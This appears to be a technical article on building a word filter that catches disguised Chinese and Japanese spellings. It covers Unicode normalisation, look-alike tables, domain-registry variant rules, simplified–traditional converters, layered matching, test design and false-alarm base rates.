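The two strings are already identical after step 2, so they have the same skeleton whatever the look-alike data contains. For these spellings, a filter can get the same result by applying NFC and deleting variation selectors, which avoids the risks of step 3.

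Step 3 also does less for Han characters than its name suggests. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the developer paultendo counted about 6,565 mappings in the Unicode 16 data across all scripts, of which about 1,400 lead to Latin letters or digits. Even if every mapping started from a Han character, the file would cover only about 6% of Unicode's unified ideographs. In *Who does confusable detection actually protect?*, paultendo explains that the data emphasises Latin because the Consortium mainly wanted to stop fake web addresses in Latin letters, which was the most urgent problem at the time.

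Hadley and Pournader warn that skeletons are not for display, since they can be a jumble of scripts, and that programs should never use them to normalise identifiers. Skeletons can also change from one Unicode version to the next, so a service has to recompute any it has stored. NFKC with case folding is safer in this respect, because it has the same kind of stability guarantee as normalisation.

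The test can also be "overly inclusive". Like the spoofing relation in Unihan, confusability is transitive, so the algorithm can pair characters that don't look alike. For example, the data equates the ordinary i with the dotless ı of Turkish because the two look the same once an accent replaces the dot. A more exact method would measure how similar the characters in each pair look, but Hadley and Pournader say this would need much more computation and better data.

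Look-alike tables and NFKC can also map the same character differently. The old long s, ſ, looks like an f but is a form of s, so *confusables.txt* maps it to f and NFKC maps it to s. paultendo found 31 such conflicts, nearly all of them styled versions of capital I, 0 and 1. A filter that uses both should apply NFKC first, so that these characters are already converted before the look-alike step. In the opposite order, teſt becomes "teft".

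A check for mixed scripts often accompanies the skeleton test and catches a Cyrillic а in "paypal". It works poorly for Japanese because Unicode's rules treat Han characters, hiragana and katakana as parts of one writing system. A katakana ロ next to a Han character therefore passes as normal, which it usually is. The check does catch a Cyrillic letter inside a Han word, but a filter should apply it only to the matched word, since a Chinese message may legitimately mention a Russian name.

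### Tables built for other purposes

Domain registries have been deciding which Han characters count as the same for more than twenty years. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, has rules for the root zone, which contains the last part of every web address, such as ".com". ICANN's *Root Zone Label Generation Rules (RZ LGR-6) Overview and Summary* (2025), a version for public comment, sorts the permitted characters into groups of variants:

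| Rules for | Permitted characters | Groups of variants |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 19,685 | 3,533 |
| Japanese | 6,532 | 785 |
| Korean | 15,930, including 11,172 Hangul syllables | 289 |

Most of the Chinese groups join simplified and traditional forms, or characters that look different but are interchangeable in meaning. Many of these variants are "allocatable", which means that someone who applies for a name may also have the variant name. A few groups join characters that look identical but differ in meaning, and ICANN generally blocks those variants so that nobody can register them. The variants specific to Japanese are mostly kana that look the same as other kana or as Han characters, and ICANN blocks all of them.

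These tables are better reviewed than most of the Unihan data. ICANN's *Root Zone LGR Project* describes a process in which a panel from each community that shares a script proposes the rules, and another panel fits them together. A company with a large multilingual filter could sensibly do the same, with native speakers drafting each table and someone else checking for conflicts.

But the root zone has to work for every language community. ICANN's Japanese rules inherit many variants from the other Han tables, so a similarity in Chinese can block a Japanese name. ICANN (2019) accepts that some of its compromises may not be ideal for a single language community. An applicant whose name is blocked can choose another, but a person writing about a museum can't avoid the word for "art" just because it resembles something in Chinese.

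Individual registries have similar tables for ordinary domain names. Under do.tel's *IDN Policy Chinese* (2017), the registry maps each character of a new Chinese name to a canonical character. The resulting string is in effect a comparison key, and any other name that produces it becomes unavailable. The owner automatically receives up to two variants of the name. ICANN's *Proposal for a Chinese Root Zone LGR CGP* traces the approach to internet standards from 2004 and 2006. These standards call for a separate variant table for each language and were meant to keep simplified and traditional versions of a name together.

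The main obstacle to using such tables in a filter is that a registry compares whole names, while a filter searches for a word anywhere in a message. If the table maps 後 to 后, the filter can find 王后 across the word boundary in 國王後來.

Japan also has tables that reduce name characters to a smaller, displayable set. The table that converts names in local government records to JIS X 0213 must provide a substitute for every character, even if the best available one is only related to the original. An older public table for this purpose, the MJ reduction map, lists possible substitutes with the grounds for each, which range from official unification rules to a guess based on similar sound and shape. A filter could use the substitutes with the strongest grounds, which mostly affect rare characters in names. The guesses are adequate for printing an address label but too weak to establish that two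 words are the same.

Converters between simplified and traditional Chinese are the most tempting shortcut because they are free and easy to install. OpenCC, the best-known open-source converter, looks up phrases as well as single characters, so it can use the neighbouring text to choose between 後 and 后. This makes its output more readable but less predictable as a matching key, because the same listed word can be converted differently alone and inside a sentence.

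Some OpenCC settings also replace vocabulary. For readers in Taiwan, OpenCC can turn 互联网 ("internet") into 網際網路, which is one character longer, so the filter has to match positions in the converted text to positions in the original. For matching, a designer would do better to convert traditional characters to simplified ones, one at a time, even though this merges some distinct characters.

### Matching the response to the evidence

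The filter should record which layer produced each match and treat the match accordingly. It can do this by searching the NFC key first, then searching a broader key only for entries it hasn't found.

| What the match depends on | Response |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spelling, NFC or deleted selectors | Treat as the listed word |
| NFKC_Casefold or the radical table | Treat as the listed word, unless a symbol such as ㎡ or ① became letters or digits, or the language uses an invisible character that the mapping deleted |
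| A variant spelling that a reviewer approved for this entry | Treat as the listed word |
| Any other variant pair | Check the context |
| Visual resemblance only | Check the context |

Hadley and Pournader recommend something similar for their look-alike data. A suspicious character should be one of several factors in deciding whether to warn someone who looks up an address. When someone registers a name, it can lead to a "soft no", which the person can appeal with more information. Since even a specialist standard for short identifiers stops at a soft no, a chatbot should be at least as careful with whole sentences.

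Reviewing entries one at a time avoids many of the problems with variant tables. A program can generate the variant spellings of each listed word for a native speaker to check, instead of folding every message. For 大学 it would generate 大學, which the reviewer should accept. For 王后 ("queen") it would generate 王後, which the reviewer should reject because it isn't a word for "queen". The filter then won't match 國王後來 ("the king later"). A list of 10,000 entries needs a lot of reviewing at first, but the program can skip every entry whose characters have no variants, and later additions come in small batches.

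A contextual check can start with word boundaries. A segmenter, a program that divides Chinese or Japanese text into words, would split 個人ローン into 個人 ("individual") and ローン ("loan"). The match for 人口 straddles these two known words, so the filter can drop it. If the segmenter finds no known words around the match, the check is inconclusive, because a disguised word would also disrupt segmentation.

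The remaining matches can go to a learned classifier, along with the original message, the listed word and the type of match. The classifier then only has to decide whether the passage uses the listed word and whether that use is harmful. Restoring the wording before judging it worked in the Chinese test of GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that this approach may work too. A person may have to check a sample in languages where the classifier is weak.

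### Testing each layer

The narrow layers have a known, finite set of cases, so a provider can test all of them:

- **Compatibility ideographs.** Each of the 1,002 must produce the same key as its ordinary counterpart. The twelve unified ideographs in the same block must stay as they are.
- **Standardised variation sequences.** The 1,002 sequences for these characters in the Unicode Consortium's *StandardizedVariants.txt* must produce the same keys.
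- **Registered variation sequences.** Every sequence in the Ideographic Variation Database must produce the key of its base character.
- **Radicals.** Each radical must produce the character in the reviewed table. The test should expect the "repeat" radical, U+2E80, to stay unchanged unless the current file gives it a counterpart.
- **Whole words.** All 25 encodings of 神社 must match one list entry, both in the middle of a sentence and at the end of a reply.

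These tests should run through the live service, not just the normalisation library, because another component may decode or alter the text first. A single failure means there is a bug, so the results need no statistical analysis.

Broader layers should be tested on pairs of real messages. Each pair should have one message that uses a listed word in an altered spelling and one harmless message that triggers the same rule. If the rule merges 後 with 后, for instance, the harmless messages should include sentences with 國王後來. Without the harmless messages, a rule that matches almost everything would get a perfect score.

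The harmless collection should also include the kinds of text that normalisation affects most:

- personal names in their registered forms
- classical Chinese and older Japanese, where 芸 can be a herb and not "art"
- text extracted from PDFs, with stray radicals
- ordinary messages in traditional Chinese, and messages that mix languages

Testers should report what each layer adds to the one before it. Suppose a filter finds 900 of 1,000 altered words after applying NFC and deleting variation selectors, and adding a variant table raises this to 950. Testers should weigh those 50 extra words against the table's extra false alarms. A combined score of 95% would hide how little the table, the riskiest layer, contributes. Testers should also build the table from one set of texts and test it on another; otherwise, they will measure how well it covers the examples used to build it.

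The collection of harmless messages has to be large. If a rule wrongly flags a fraction *f* of harmless messages, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* independent messages is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*fn*). This falls to 5% when *fn* is about 3. Seeing no false alarms in 3,000 messages therefore gives 95% confidence only that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%.

### When harmful text is rare

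A false-alarm rate that sounds negligible can still swamp a filter. The following figures are all assumed, for illustration only:

| Assumed input | Value |
|---|---|
| Messages a day | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful messages whose spelling only the broad table can match | 100, or 1 in 10,000 |
| Share of those that the table finds | 90% |
| Share of the other messages that the table wrongly flags | 0.5% |

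The table finds 100 × 0.9 = 90 harmful messages a day. It also flags 999,900 × 0.005, or about 5,000 others. The share of its matches that are correct is

90 ÷ (90 + 5,000) = 1.8%

The service would block about 55 harmless messages for every harmful one. A moderator reviewing a random sample of the matches might reasonably conclude that the filter was broken.

Now suppose a contextual check follows, confirming 90% of the true matches and clearing 98% of the false ones. That leaves 81 harmful messages and 100 harmless ones, so 45% of the remaining matches are correct. This is a big improvement, and the slower check runs on only about 5,090 messages instead of a million. But most of the people the service then blocks have still done nothing wrong, so even a confirmed match might call for a warning or human review before a suspension.

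For half of the broad table's own matches to be correct without any further check, it could wrongly flag at most 90 of the 999,900 other messages, or about one in 11,000. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this standard, the testers would need to run it on about 33,000 harmless messages with no false matches.
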